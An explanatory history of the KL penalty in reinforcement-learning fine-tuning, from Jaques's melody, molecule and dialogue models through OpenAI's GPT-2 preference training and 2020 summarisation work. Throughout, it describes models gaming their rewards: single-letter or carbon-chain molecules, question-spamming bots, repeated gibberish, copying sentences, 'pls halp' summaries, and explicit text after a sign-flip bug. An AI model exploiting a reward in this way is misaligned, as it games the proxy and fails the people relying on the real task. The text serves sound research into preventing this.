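The pretrained model was a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, trained on 30,000 songs. Jaques and colleagues based the rewards on rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. Among other things, a melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of its key), follow large leaps with a move back, avoid playing one note more than four times in a row, and contain motifs, which they defined as bars with at least three different notes. They called these rules an incomplete measure of success. They then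 generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often the melodies followed the rules.

| Measure (per cent) | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repeat | 63.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Notes out of key | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 28.7 |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
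| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 37.1 |

Excessive repetition almost disappeared, which is unsurprising because each excessive repeat carried a 100-point penalty. With c = 0.5, that amounts to 200 nats, far more than any preference in the pretrained model could offset. A unique highest note, by contrast, earned 3 points at the end of the melody, and performance on that measure got worse. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small reward. The discount probably contributed too, since a reward at the end has almost no influence on a note chosen ten steps earlier.

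G-learning did much worse than Ψ-learning on several rules, even though the two methods have the same exact optimum. It also stayed closest to the pretrained probabilities and earned slightly less reward, and the team suggests that this trade-off could explain its weaker scores. But methods with the same optimum should make the same trade-off, so the cause must lie in the training. One possible cause is that the networks began with the pretrained weights. If a network starts out producing log p, its policy under Ψ-learning is the pretrained model, but its policy under G-learning is proportional to p², which counts the pretrained model's probabilities twice.

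The best evidence that the penalty preserved learned knowledge is a comparison with a fourth model, which also began as a copy of the pretrained network but was trained on the music rules alone. By the end, the average log-probability that the frozen copy assigned to the fourth model's notes had fallen to −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of 0.026, or about 1 in 38, which is roughly what random notes would receive. Starting from pretrained weights was therefore not enough to preserve what the network had learned. The three models trained with the log p term also drifted from the data, but their averages stayed above −3.65 through three million training steps.

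A larger c, meaning a stronger penalty, kept the melodies even closer to the data, but Jaques and colleagues chose 0.5 because they thought the results sounded better.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also compared the models' melodies. In each of 192 ratings, a worker heard two melodies and said which they preferred. All three tuned models beat the pretrained one by a wide margin, and Q and Ψ both beat G. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the music, but the penalty's contribution is unclear because the study left out the model trained on rules alone. The study also found no benefit from the entropy term, since listeners did not clearly prefer Ψ-learning to Q-learning, which lacks that term.

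The penalty was mainly meant to retain what the model had learned in pretraining, but from the start, before it was used with human preferences, it was also meant to protect against flawed rewards. Magenta explained in 2016 that the log p term should keep the model creative "rather than learning a simple composition that can easily exploit these rewards". The 2017 paper likewise says that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted".

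### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES. Creatine, for example, is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N. A network can learn to produce such strings the way it learns melodies, but only 30.3 per cent of the pretrained network's strings were valid. The rest broke the rules of the notation or described impossible molecules.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded validity, ease of synthesis, a standard score for drug-likeness, and logP, which measures whether a substance dissolves more readily in octanol or water and matters for how drugs behave in the body. They used Ψ-learning with c = 2.85. The model learned to exploit this reward by producing the one-letter molecule N over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, CCCCC and so on, which has an unrealistically high logP.

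The KL penalty was meant to keep the model near real molecules, but it did not prevent this. So the team added penalties to the reward for strings shorter than any in the training data and for carbon chains longer than any in the data.

Their explanation of a later result suggests why the KL penalty was too weak. Carbon is very common in the training data, so the pretrained model gives it a high probability almost everywhere. If that model gives each further C in a chain a probability of 0.9, twenty more add only 2.1 nats, which at c = 2.85 lowers the reward by about 6 points. A KL penalty strongly discourages an exploit only if the reference model gives it a low probability. A repetitive string can be very probable and still be useless, and a one-letter string has few tokens over which a penalty could accumulate.

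With the repaired reward, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent. Mean logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. But the mean drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward. The model had moved towards simple molecules with a lot of carbon, because these are more often valid and do well on the other measures. Jaques and colleagues proposed repairing the reward again, with a higher reward for drug-likeness and better domain knowledge. They did not test a molecule model without the KL penalty, so their results don't show how much worse it would have been.

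### Learning from recorded conversations

A dialogue model that learns by trial and error needs people to talk to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from existing data, points out that this is tedious for them because the model mostly produces nonsense early in training. The model could also learn something offensive before anyone has checked it. In the 2019 project, Jaques and colleagues therefore trained their models on a fixed set of conversations and tested them with people only afterwards.

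The researchers put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and, over several months, collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's answer. They then computed rewards from these pairs. Most of the rewards measured how the user had reacted: positive sentiment, a change from negative to positive sentiment, the length of the conversation, the number of words typed, and laughter. Two depended on the bot's own words. One measured how similar its answer was in meaning to the user's message, and the other measured whether it asked a question, with half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

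Learning from a fixed dataset makes the winner's curse in Q-learning much worse. An agent that can explore corrects its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates, but an agent limited to fixed data can't, so it keeps preferring the replies it knows least about. The bots' vocabulary of 20,000 words adds to the problem. If all words are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of two words is overrated by 0.56 on average, and the highest-rated of 20,000 by about 4.

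As in G-learning, the KL penalty replaces the maximum with a soft one:

β log Σ_a p(a|s) exp(value/β)

With the same errors and β = 1, this overstates the true value by at most 0.5 on average, however many words there are. Words to which the pretrained model assigns low probability also get little weight in the sum, and these tend to be the words missing from the recorded conversations. Jaques and colleagues give this as the reason for the log p term, which steers the bot towards language that is realistic and probably present in the data. They say they were the first to use KL control from a pretrained model for this purpose. Their penalty coefficient was 2.

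As a second protection against overestimates, the network computed each future value five times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time, and the training used the lowest result. In one variant, the reference was a weighted average of several of the dialogue models.

Dialogue fits the LMDP assumption less neatly than melodies do. Within an answer, each token fixes the next state, but after the last token the user replies, and the bot can't choose that reply. Suppose a remark makes the user laugh one time in ten, for a reward of 4, and otherwise earns nothing, so that it is worth 0.4 on average. The linear equation with β = 1 would value it at log(0.9 + 0.1e⁴), or 1.85, as if the bot could make laughter more likely by accepting a KL penalty. The rule that Jaques and colleagues used avoids most of this error, since it roughly averages over the replies in the data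 before taking the exponential. But the bot's optimal policy then no longer simply reweights whole conversations by their exponentiated reward.

### What people thought of the bots

The team compared three versions of their method with three baselines, none of which penalised divergence. Batch Q was ordinary Q-learning that started from the pretrained weights. Batch Q + MC added the lowest-of-five rule. DBCQ, which the team adapted from an existing method for learning from fixed data, drew several candidates from the pretrained model and picked the one with the highest estimated value.

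Jaques and colleagues then put the bots back on the website and recruited 90 Mechanical Turk workers, who gave 718 ratings, each after at least three exchanges with a bot. The workers scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Batch Q | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
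| Batch Q + MC | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL control, Q | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL control, Ψ | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL control, Ψ with averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.44 |

As a group, the KL-control bots did significantly better than the baselines. The individual totals have margins of error between 1.5 and 2 points, so the order among the three KL versions means little. The clearest gain was in fluency, as expected from a penalty on unlikely language. All the bots were poor in absolute terms, and none reached 3 out of 7 for quality.

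A footnote gives a more informative comparison, between the trained bots and the pretrained model itself. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from users, but people did not rate their quality any higher. So the bots beat the baselines on quality because they avoided damage that reinforcement learning would otherwise have done, and the rewards added nothing that raters recognised as better conversation. The team thought their rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

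Batch Q's language was visibly damaged. It asked a question in every turn and always used all 30 tokens allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The KL-control bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, presumably because users in the recorded conversations had responded well to that.

Two different faults could produce behaviour like Batch Q's. The garbled language may come from overestimated values, which more conversations would correct. But questions really did earn reward, so a bot with perfect estimates would also ask them constantly. The experiment did not separate the two faults, and the same penalty restrained both. Jaques and colleagues introduce the penalty as a remedy for overestimation, then argue that it may be especially necessary in dialogue because nobody knows the true reward and exploiting a substitute can make conversations worse.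 The team also trained for only 800 to 1,000 small batches and kept the best checkpoint, which limits how far a model can move even without the penalty.

The results for the KL version of Q-learning also suggested that the reward was a rough substitute. In a comparison of each method's ten best conversations, it drew the most reward from users, yet its total rating was the lowest of the three KL versions.

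The team also trained separate bots on one reward each, all with the KL penalty. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment did best, with a total of 15.40. The bot rewarded only for asking questions came second, at 14.71, and had the highest fluency of all. It exploited its reward easily, but with the penalty it did so in readable English, and people didn't seem to mind.

A bot trained on explicit feedback, users' upvotes and downvotes, scored only 13.00. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals such as sentiment were a more scalable way to learn what people like, because users rarely voted. The votes came from volunteers during a chat, so the result did not show what a model could learn from people whose job was to compare its outputs.

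## Fine-tuning language models from human preferences in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human judgments to train GPT-2, a language model, in its 774-million-parameter version. They hired labellers through Scale AI to compare short texts that GPT-2 had written. They trained a second network to predict the labellers' choices, then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write text that this network scored highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Lambert calls this the first RLHF paper on language models, although Florian Böhm and colleagues also learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations at about the same time.

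This project was meant as safety research, whereas earlier uses of the penalty on sequence models aimed at better melodies, molecules and chatbots. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* recounts that a 2017 prototype, built on an older kind of recurrent network, did not look promising enough to scale up, and that Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says the motivation was to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Earlier work on learning human preferences had mostly used Atari games and simulated robots.

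### From comparisons to a reward

The team gave GPT-2 four tasks. In two of them it continued an excerpt from a book with 24 more tokens, which had to be either cheerful or vividly descriptive. In the others it summarised a news article or a Reddit post in up to 75 tokens. Training followed the same steps each time:

1. The reference model, ρ, writes four outputs for each prompt, and a labeller picks the best one.
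2. A reward model learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. A new policy, π, starts as a copy of ρ. PPO trains it for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one output.
4. In some runs, labellers also compare outputs from π while it trains, and the team retrains the reward model on all the labels so far.

The reward model is itself a copy of the language model with a new final layer, because judging text requires understanding it. It takes the probability that a labeller picks output b to be

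exp(r_b) / Σ_i exp(r_i)

where the sum covers all four outputs. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first output has a 48 per cent chance of being the choice. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

The team then shifted and scaled the scores so that those for outputs from ρ had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This makes β the number of standard deviations of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. β has no definite unit when the scale of the reward is arbitrary.

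The reference was a modified version of GPT-2. For the two style tasks, the team first trained it further on books. For all four tasks, they also lowered its temperature by dividing the network's raw scores for each token by a number T below 1. With T = 0.5, the value for news articles, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This improves the quality of samples, but it also makes the penalty for unusual words larger than it would be if the penalty measured divergence from GPT-2 itself.

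### The penalised reward, token by token

PPO did not train on r alone. Ziegler and colleagues used the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt and y the output. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the second term is β times the KL divergence. For a single output it can have either sign, so the policy earns a small bonus whenever it happens to write something that has become less likely than it was under ρ.

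The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty is also a sum over tokens. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reconstructs the method from OpenAI's released code, reports that the code applies the penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. For example, if β is 0.15 and an output of three tokens has log ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 and a score of 0.4, the tokens receive rewards of about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. These add up to 0.36, the same as R for the whole output.

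The sum matches because the team did not discount later rewards, whereas the designers of the 2017 melody models did. The optimum was therefore the exponentially tilted distribution over complete outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues say they follow the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and her co-authors in using a KL constraint to stop the new model from "drifting too far" from the original. The 2017 paper cited Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik, but Ziegler and colleagues do not. The penalty therefore reached RLHF from control theory indirectly, through Jaques's work, and without Todorov and Kappen's reasons for using it. The team kept Jaques's objective and frozen reference model but replaced her variants of Q-learning with PPO.

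### What the penalty was for

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy close to "the range where r is valid" (r is the learned reward), and it is part of the task definition for the style tasks.

The entropy bonus comes from earlier work. Jaques and colleagues had valued it in 2019 because dialogue models tend to repeat a small number of replies.

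The KL term also helped define the task. For the cheerful continuations, labellers had to choose "the most positive and happy continuation", and their instructions did not mention whether it made sense or followed from the excerpt. The team relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. It can encourage both because ρ(y|x) is the probability of the continuation given this particular excerpt. A garbled sentence has a low probability after any excerpt, and a sensible sentence about the wrong subject has a low probability after this one.

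In *Sequence Tutor*, rules similarly corrected certain properties of a melody and the pretrained model supplied the rest. Nobody could have written rules for everything that makes a melody good. The labellers, however, could easily have judged whether a sentence made sense, but the team chose to leave coherence to the reference model.

One purpose of the penalty, keeping the policy where r is valid, changed because the reward was now learned. The nearest forerunner is the 2019 dialogue work, where the penalty kept the bot near recorded conversations because its estimates of future reward were unreliable elsewhere. In that work, a fixed formula gave the reward for a recorded reply, and the errors were in predicting how much reward would follow. At OpenAI, the reward itself was a prediction. The reward model was trained, at least at first, on samples from ρ, so the team's evidence about the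 reward came from the same distribution that the penalty used as its reference. Divergence from ρ therefore roughly measured how far the policy had moved beyond that evidence. No earlier reference, whether passive dynamics, a previous policy or a network trained on melodies, had this connection with the reward.

The method uses a single coefficient, β, both to keep the text coherent and to keep it within the range where the reward model is valid, but these purposes call for different values. The right β for coherence depends on how much oddness one would accept for more cheer, while the right β for validity depends on how quickly the reward model becomes inaccurate as the policy moves away from the original model. Even if the reward model judged cheerfulness perfectly, the style tasks would need the penalty, because cheerful nonsense is not a good continuation.

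### Steering towards a fixed divergence

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust itself. After each batch, a controller computes

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

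If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. If the measured divergence is 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1 per cent. Each correction is small, but 35 increases of 2 per cent double β, and a run with batches of 1,024 episodes has almost 2,000 corrections.

The adaptive variant of PPO from 2017 also adjusted its penalty to reach a target KL divergence, but it measured divergence from the policy before the latest update. The 2019 controller measured it from the frozen reference policy ρ, so it controlled how far the policy moved over the whole of training. Its stated purpose was to make experiments comparable, and it holds the divergence near the target rather than only capping it. If the policy stays closer to ρ than the target, the controller lowers β until the policy moves further away,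 whether or not the reward is reliable at that distance.

The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 per token, which means that the tokens the policy chooses are typically about one and a half times as probable as they were under ρ. These differences compound over a whole continuation, so a policy 10 nats from ρ could write nothing except a kind of continuation that ρ produces once in about 22,000 attempts. The team's main models for these tasks were trained on 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each. Those 20,000 continuations would contain about one example of that kind. At 6 nats, the same calculation gives about 50 examples.

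A policy need not diverge in this way, and the reward model can generalise from few examples because it starts with GPT-2's knowledge of language. Still, a divergence of 10 nats is enough to take a policy to the edge of the labelled data.

For summaries, the team instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Because the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, the penalty for 10 nats of divergence equals one standard deviation of reward on news articles and 0.3 on Reddit posts. For each standard deviation of reward, the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of an output by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 3 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.03.

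PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library includes a version of the controller and cites the 2019 paper for it. But according to Lambert, most modern implementations of RLHF use a fixed coefficient instead.

### Comparing the policies with the exact optimum

To study the method with a known reward, the team replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was a positive review, and a simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the higher reward. A policy trained on a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's reward.

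Because the reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could also calculate the best achievable result. They identified the optimal policy as the tilted distribution and estimated its reward by sampling many continuations from ρ and weighting each by exp(r/β). This applies the sampling method of path-integral control to sentences.

The comparison used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. After two million episodes, the length of the main experiments, the trained policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Some of that divergence came from changes that brought no reward. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall came largely from stopping early rather than from an inherent limit of PPO.

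Allowing more divergence raised the reward further but made the text less natural. At these larger divergences, the team could no longer estimate the optimum because too few samples from ρ had any weight, as in Kappen's simulations.

### Training without the penalty

The team then trained a model on the classifier's reward without a penalty. The paper shows its continuations of three excerpts on different subjects, and all three are identical: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end.

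A second model was trained with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. Its target entropy was 30 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about ten trillion continuations, but all the samples were still gibberish, and most contained "Love this ride instantly". Both models had a mean score of about +8.0, at which the classifier assigns a 99.97 per cent probability that a text is positive.

This experiment separates the two parts of the KL penalty, because an entropy bonus keeps the log π term and omits log ρ. Rewarding variety alone did not produce readable text, so the readability in the other runs must have come from log ρ. The melody experiments of 2017 support this conclusion, since the entropy term brought no clear benefit there.

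The samples are strong evidence that the style tasks needed the penalty for coherence. They are weaker evidence about where a learned reward is valid, because the reward here was a fixed classifier that the experiment treated as correct by definition, so the gibberish counted as an excellent result. A classifier trained on reviews has presumably never seen such text, so its confidence means little. A reward model trained on human choices could fail in the same way, but the team did not publish samples from a language model trained on human choices without the penalty.

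A penalty can also be too weak. A reproduction in ICLR Blogposts closely matched OpenAI's learning curves for the style tasks, but training on summaries was slow and brittle. One summary of a Reddit post about family conflict consists mostly of the sentence "We're dating now", repeated many times. It had a reward of 2.09, about two standard deviations above the average, and a log ratio of 19.45. The total after the penalty was still 1.50, which implies a β of about 0.03. Once a sentence has been repeated a few times, a language model usually assigns a fairly high probability to another repetition, so each one adds few nats per token to the log ratio. The carbon chains in the molecule experiments had incurred little penalty for much the same reason. This was a single unsuccessful run, and it does not show that OpenAI's own models had the same fault.

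### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the continuations of the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those of the original in 88 per cent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. They also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the review classifier in 77 per cent of cases. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts and a majority vote among three labellers.

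Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about as well as those trained on 5,000, and so did models whose labellers had judged the current policy's outputs throughout training. A reward model trained only on the reference's outputs therefore seems to have been good enough for these simple tasks when the policy was 6 to 10 nats from the reference. This is consistent with the penalty having kept the policy where r was valid, but doesn't prove that it did, because the team did not repeat the human comparisons at much larger divergences.

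Summarization needed 60,000 labels, and its results were harder to interpret. The table gives the share of texts on which labellers preferred the trained model's output.

| Trained model compared with | Reddit posts (per cent) | News articles (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97 | 80 |
| Human-written summaries | 96 | 84 |
| A model trained without fresh labels | 64 | 65 |
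| The first three sentences of the text | 45 | 40 |

A model of this size had learned to copy from the source rather than to write better summaries than people had written for the articles. It reproduced whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, though it skipped greetings and other uninformative openings.

Copying had the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But this does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers judged accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suggests that labellers chose whichever summary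 copied because this let them work quickly. Two researchers choosing the best of four summaries agreed about 60 per cent of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time.

The KL penalty was poorly suited to preventing copying. When summarising news articles, the original GPT-2 already copied about 8 per cent of its sentences from them. If each sentence were copied independently, a summary of three copied sentences would add about 7.5 nats to the KL divergence, which at β = 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.75 standard deviations. For Reddit posts, where it copied nearly 4 per cent and β was 0.03, the penalty would be only 0.3 standard deviations. Copied sentences are also fluent, so their wording does not make them improbable under a language model.

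The reward model was not clearly at fault either, since it correctly predicted that labellers would favour copying. The labels did not match what the researchers wanted, and staying within the range where r predicts the labels does not correct that mismatch.

Changing the starting model had a much larger effect. When the team started with a GPT-2 model already trained on human-written summaries, the final model copied whole sentences only 6 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 30 per cent for news articles. It was also less accurate, with 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries correct, and labellers liked it less. This suggests that the starting model can determine which of several high-reward behaviours training produces, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the penalty.

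### Fresh labels as another remedy

The penalty was one of the team's safeguards against an unreliable reward model. They warn that if π moves far from ρ, the reward model will have to score outputs unlike those it was trained on. To prevent this, they also collected new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. They collected three-quarters of the new labels in the first half of training.

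The KL penalty keeps the policy π close to the original language model ρ, and so close to the text on which the reward model was first trained. Collecting new human labels on samples from π extends the reward model's training data to the text π now produces. This can allow π to move further from ρ, including to outputs that a strong penalty would rule out even if they were good. It also makes the penalty a poorer guide to how far π is from the reward model's training data, because after several rounds of labelling that data comes from many versions of π, while the penalty still measures distance from ρ.

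On summaries, labellers preferred the models trained with fresh labels about 65 per cent of the time, and OpenAI reports that models trained without them performed poorly. The size of the benefit is uncertain because training runs varied considerably. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time, which suggests a lot of noise.

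Collecting labels during training also caused problems. Scale had about half an hour to return each batch, which made quality control difficult, and by the time it identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues think this is partly why they failed to notice and penalise the labellers' preference for copying. They recommended alternating between collecting a large batch of labels and training the policy with the reward model frozen, with each new batch of labels collected on samples from the updated policy.

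Ziegler and colleagues also hoped to use a single network for both the policy and the reward model, partly because this might keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. This didn't work because the shared network overfitted the reward model's labels, of which there were at most 60,000, compared with two million episodes for the policy.

### The reversed sign

During one run, a bug in a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The team notes that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting model was optimized for negative sentiment but still wrote fluent English.

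At first sight, reversing the penalty should have made matters worse, since a model paid to diverge from ρ ought to write gibberish. The explanation is probably that the two reversals cancelled for the penalty. Write k for β log(π/ρ), so that the correct total is r − k. Reversing the whole total gives −r + k, which does pay for divergence. But if the code had already changed −k to +k before reversing the total, the result is −(r + k), or −r − k. The reward is reversed and the penalty works normally. A video script written by Jai and reworked by Writer, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the bug along these lines, while noting that OpenAI never revealed the exact details. On this reading, the optimum was

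ρ(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β) / Z

which is a correctly regularised model with the opposite goal.

The instructions for cheerful continuations told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. With the reward's sign reversed, explicit text earned the highest reward, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. If one in a thousand of the reference model's continuations had been explicit, producing only those would have required a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, well within the 10 nats the team allowed in their ordinary sentiment runs.

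The KL penalty kept the text fluent and close to the language GPT-2 had learned, as intended. As a result, a bug that would otherwise have produced nonsense produced, in the team's words, "maximally bad output". A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does well, which for GPT-2 was writing plausible English. GPT-2 had no particular tendency to write only decent English, so the penalty could not keep the output decent when the reward failed.

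Accurate labels could not help either, because the code rewarded the model for the explicit text that labellers correctly marked as bad. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line.

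## Summarisation and InstructGPT: the penalty as a guard against overoptimisation

OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned to copy because its labellers preferred copied sentences. For the next attempt, OpenAI changed how it collected judgements and which model served as the reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They weakened the KL penalty in stages and asked people to judge the results, which produced the first human-judged curve of reward-model overoptimisation for a language model.

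Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to requests that customers typed into OpenAI's website, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Both projects used models from the GPT-3 family, the successor to GPT-2.

### A supervised model as the reference

In most of its 2019 summarisation runs, OpenAI measured the policy's divergence from GPT-2 at a lowered temperature. Stiennon and colleagues first trained a model on human-written summaries from a filtered set of about 123,000 Reddit posts. This supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model generated the first summaries for labellers to compare, supplied the initial weights for the policy and the reward model, and served as the reference for the KL penalty. The reward had the same form as in 2019, with the SFT model's distribution, π_SFT, replacing ρ.

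Using the SFT model as the reference changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose that a pretrained model writes a proper summary once in 100 attempts and an SFT model does so half the time. A policy that always writes a proper summary, and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among proper summaries, has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the pretrained model but only 0.7 nats from the SFT model. With the SFT reference, the policy is penalised little for doing the task at all, and most of the penalty comes from how its summaries differ from the SFT model's.

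The coefficient also became easier to interpret. Labellers now compared two summaries at a time, and the reward model learned scores whose difference is the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. β is therefore the penalty, in log odds, per nat of KL divergence. In the main runs β was 0.05, and the policy with 6.7 billion parameters ended 14 nats from its reference, so its average penalty was 0.7. A score difference of that size corresponds to a predicted two-in-three chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary.

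Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore and "deterring it from ...". It also keeps the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". OpenAI's shorter public account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes only the effect, that the penalty "incentivizes the policy to remain close to the supervised initialization".

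The entropy bonus had a narrower use here than in the melody experiments, where listeners were supposed to hear varied tunes. Stiennon and colleagues set the temperature to zero in the final evaluations, so each model always chose its most likely next token. Variety therefore mattered only during training, when a policy has to keep trying alternatives to discover better ones.

The penalty no longer served its third purpose from 2019, which was to define part of the task. The style tasks had relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. In 2020, the labellers were instructed to consider clarity and accuracy as well as how well a summary captured the post, so the reward now covered coherence.

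Stiennon and colleagues also protected the pretrained policy by giving it and the value function separate networks. PPO uses the value function to estimate how much reward will follow. In OpenAI's earlier work, from 2019, the two shared a network, so updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The separate networks earned more reward.

Labellers preferred the summaries of the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. The copying problem did not return. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied 46 per cent of its text from the posts, measured by shared pairs of words, compared with 49 per cent for the SFT model. The improved labelling and the new reference could each have contributed, but OpenAI did not test them separately. Labellers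 now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

### Weakening the penalty until the summaries got worse

A reward model has limited capacity and learns from relatively few comparisons, so optimising against it should stop helping at some point. To find out when, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of β against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

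Three of these policies had coefficients β of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the SFT model. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five. If the scores of the SFT model's outputs were normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy would be s²/(2β²) nats away, and halving β would multiply the divergence by four. With s = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the optimum would be 50 nats away. The length of training, as well as the penalty, may therefore have limited the third policy's divergence to 19 nats.

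The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the divergence averaged more than 5 nats per token, and a typical token was at least 180 times as probable as under the SFT model.

People liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted that people would like them even more, but their actual preference fell. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human judgement, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. Stiennon and colleagues show the peak in human preference on a graph but don't state its position as a number, which would apply only to that reward model and optimisation method.

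The samples from the policy at 250 nats show what kind of text the reward model scored highly. For a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" For a post about a broken fridge, it begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the published samples contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and some variant of "thoghtwise", and many end with "pls halp".

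Unlike the gibberish that GPT-2 wrote in 2019 without a penalty, these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, presumably because the reward model had learned to compare a summary with its post. That comparison still worked under heavy optimisation, although the reward model's preference for readable English no longer did.

The pleas for help probably exaggerate a feature that suited most of the training data. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many of their writers wanted advice. Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to a human-written summary, the smaller reward model preferred the altered version about 66 per cent of the time, and the larger one only about 25 per cent.

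Both reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63 to 66 per cent of the time, whereas human judges preferred it about 76 per cent of the time. Such a mild bias does little damage when a policy is choosing among ordinary summaries, but a policy that can move 250 nats will find texts in which such biases outweigh everything else.

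Quality also rose and then fell when the team optimised ROUGE instead of a learned reward. ROUGE is a standard formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Later research on scaling laws measured the same pattern using a larger reward model in place of human judges.

### Distance from the reference and damage to the summaries

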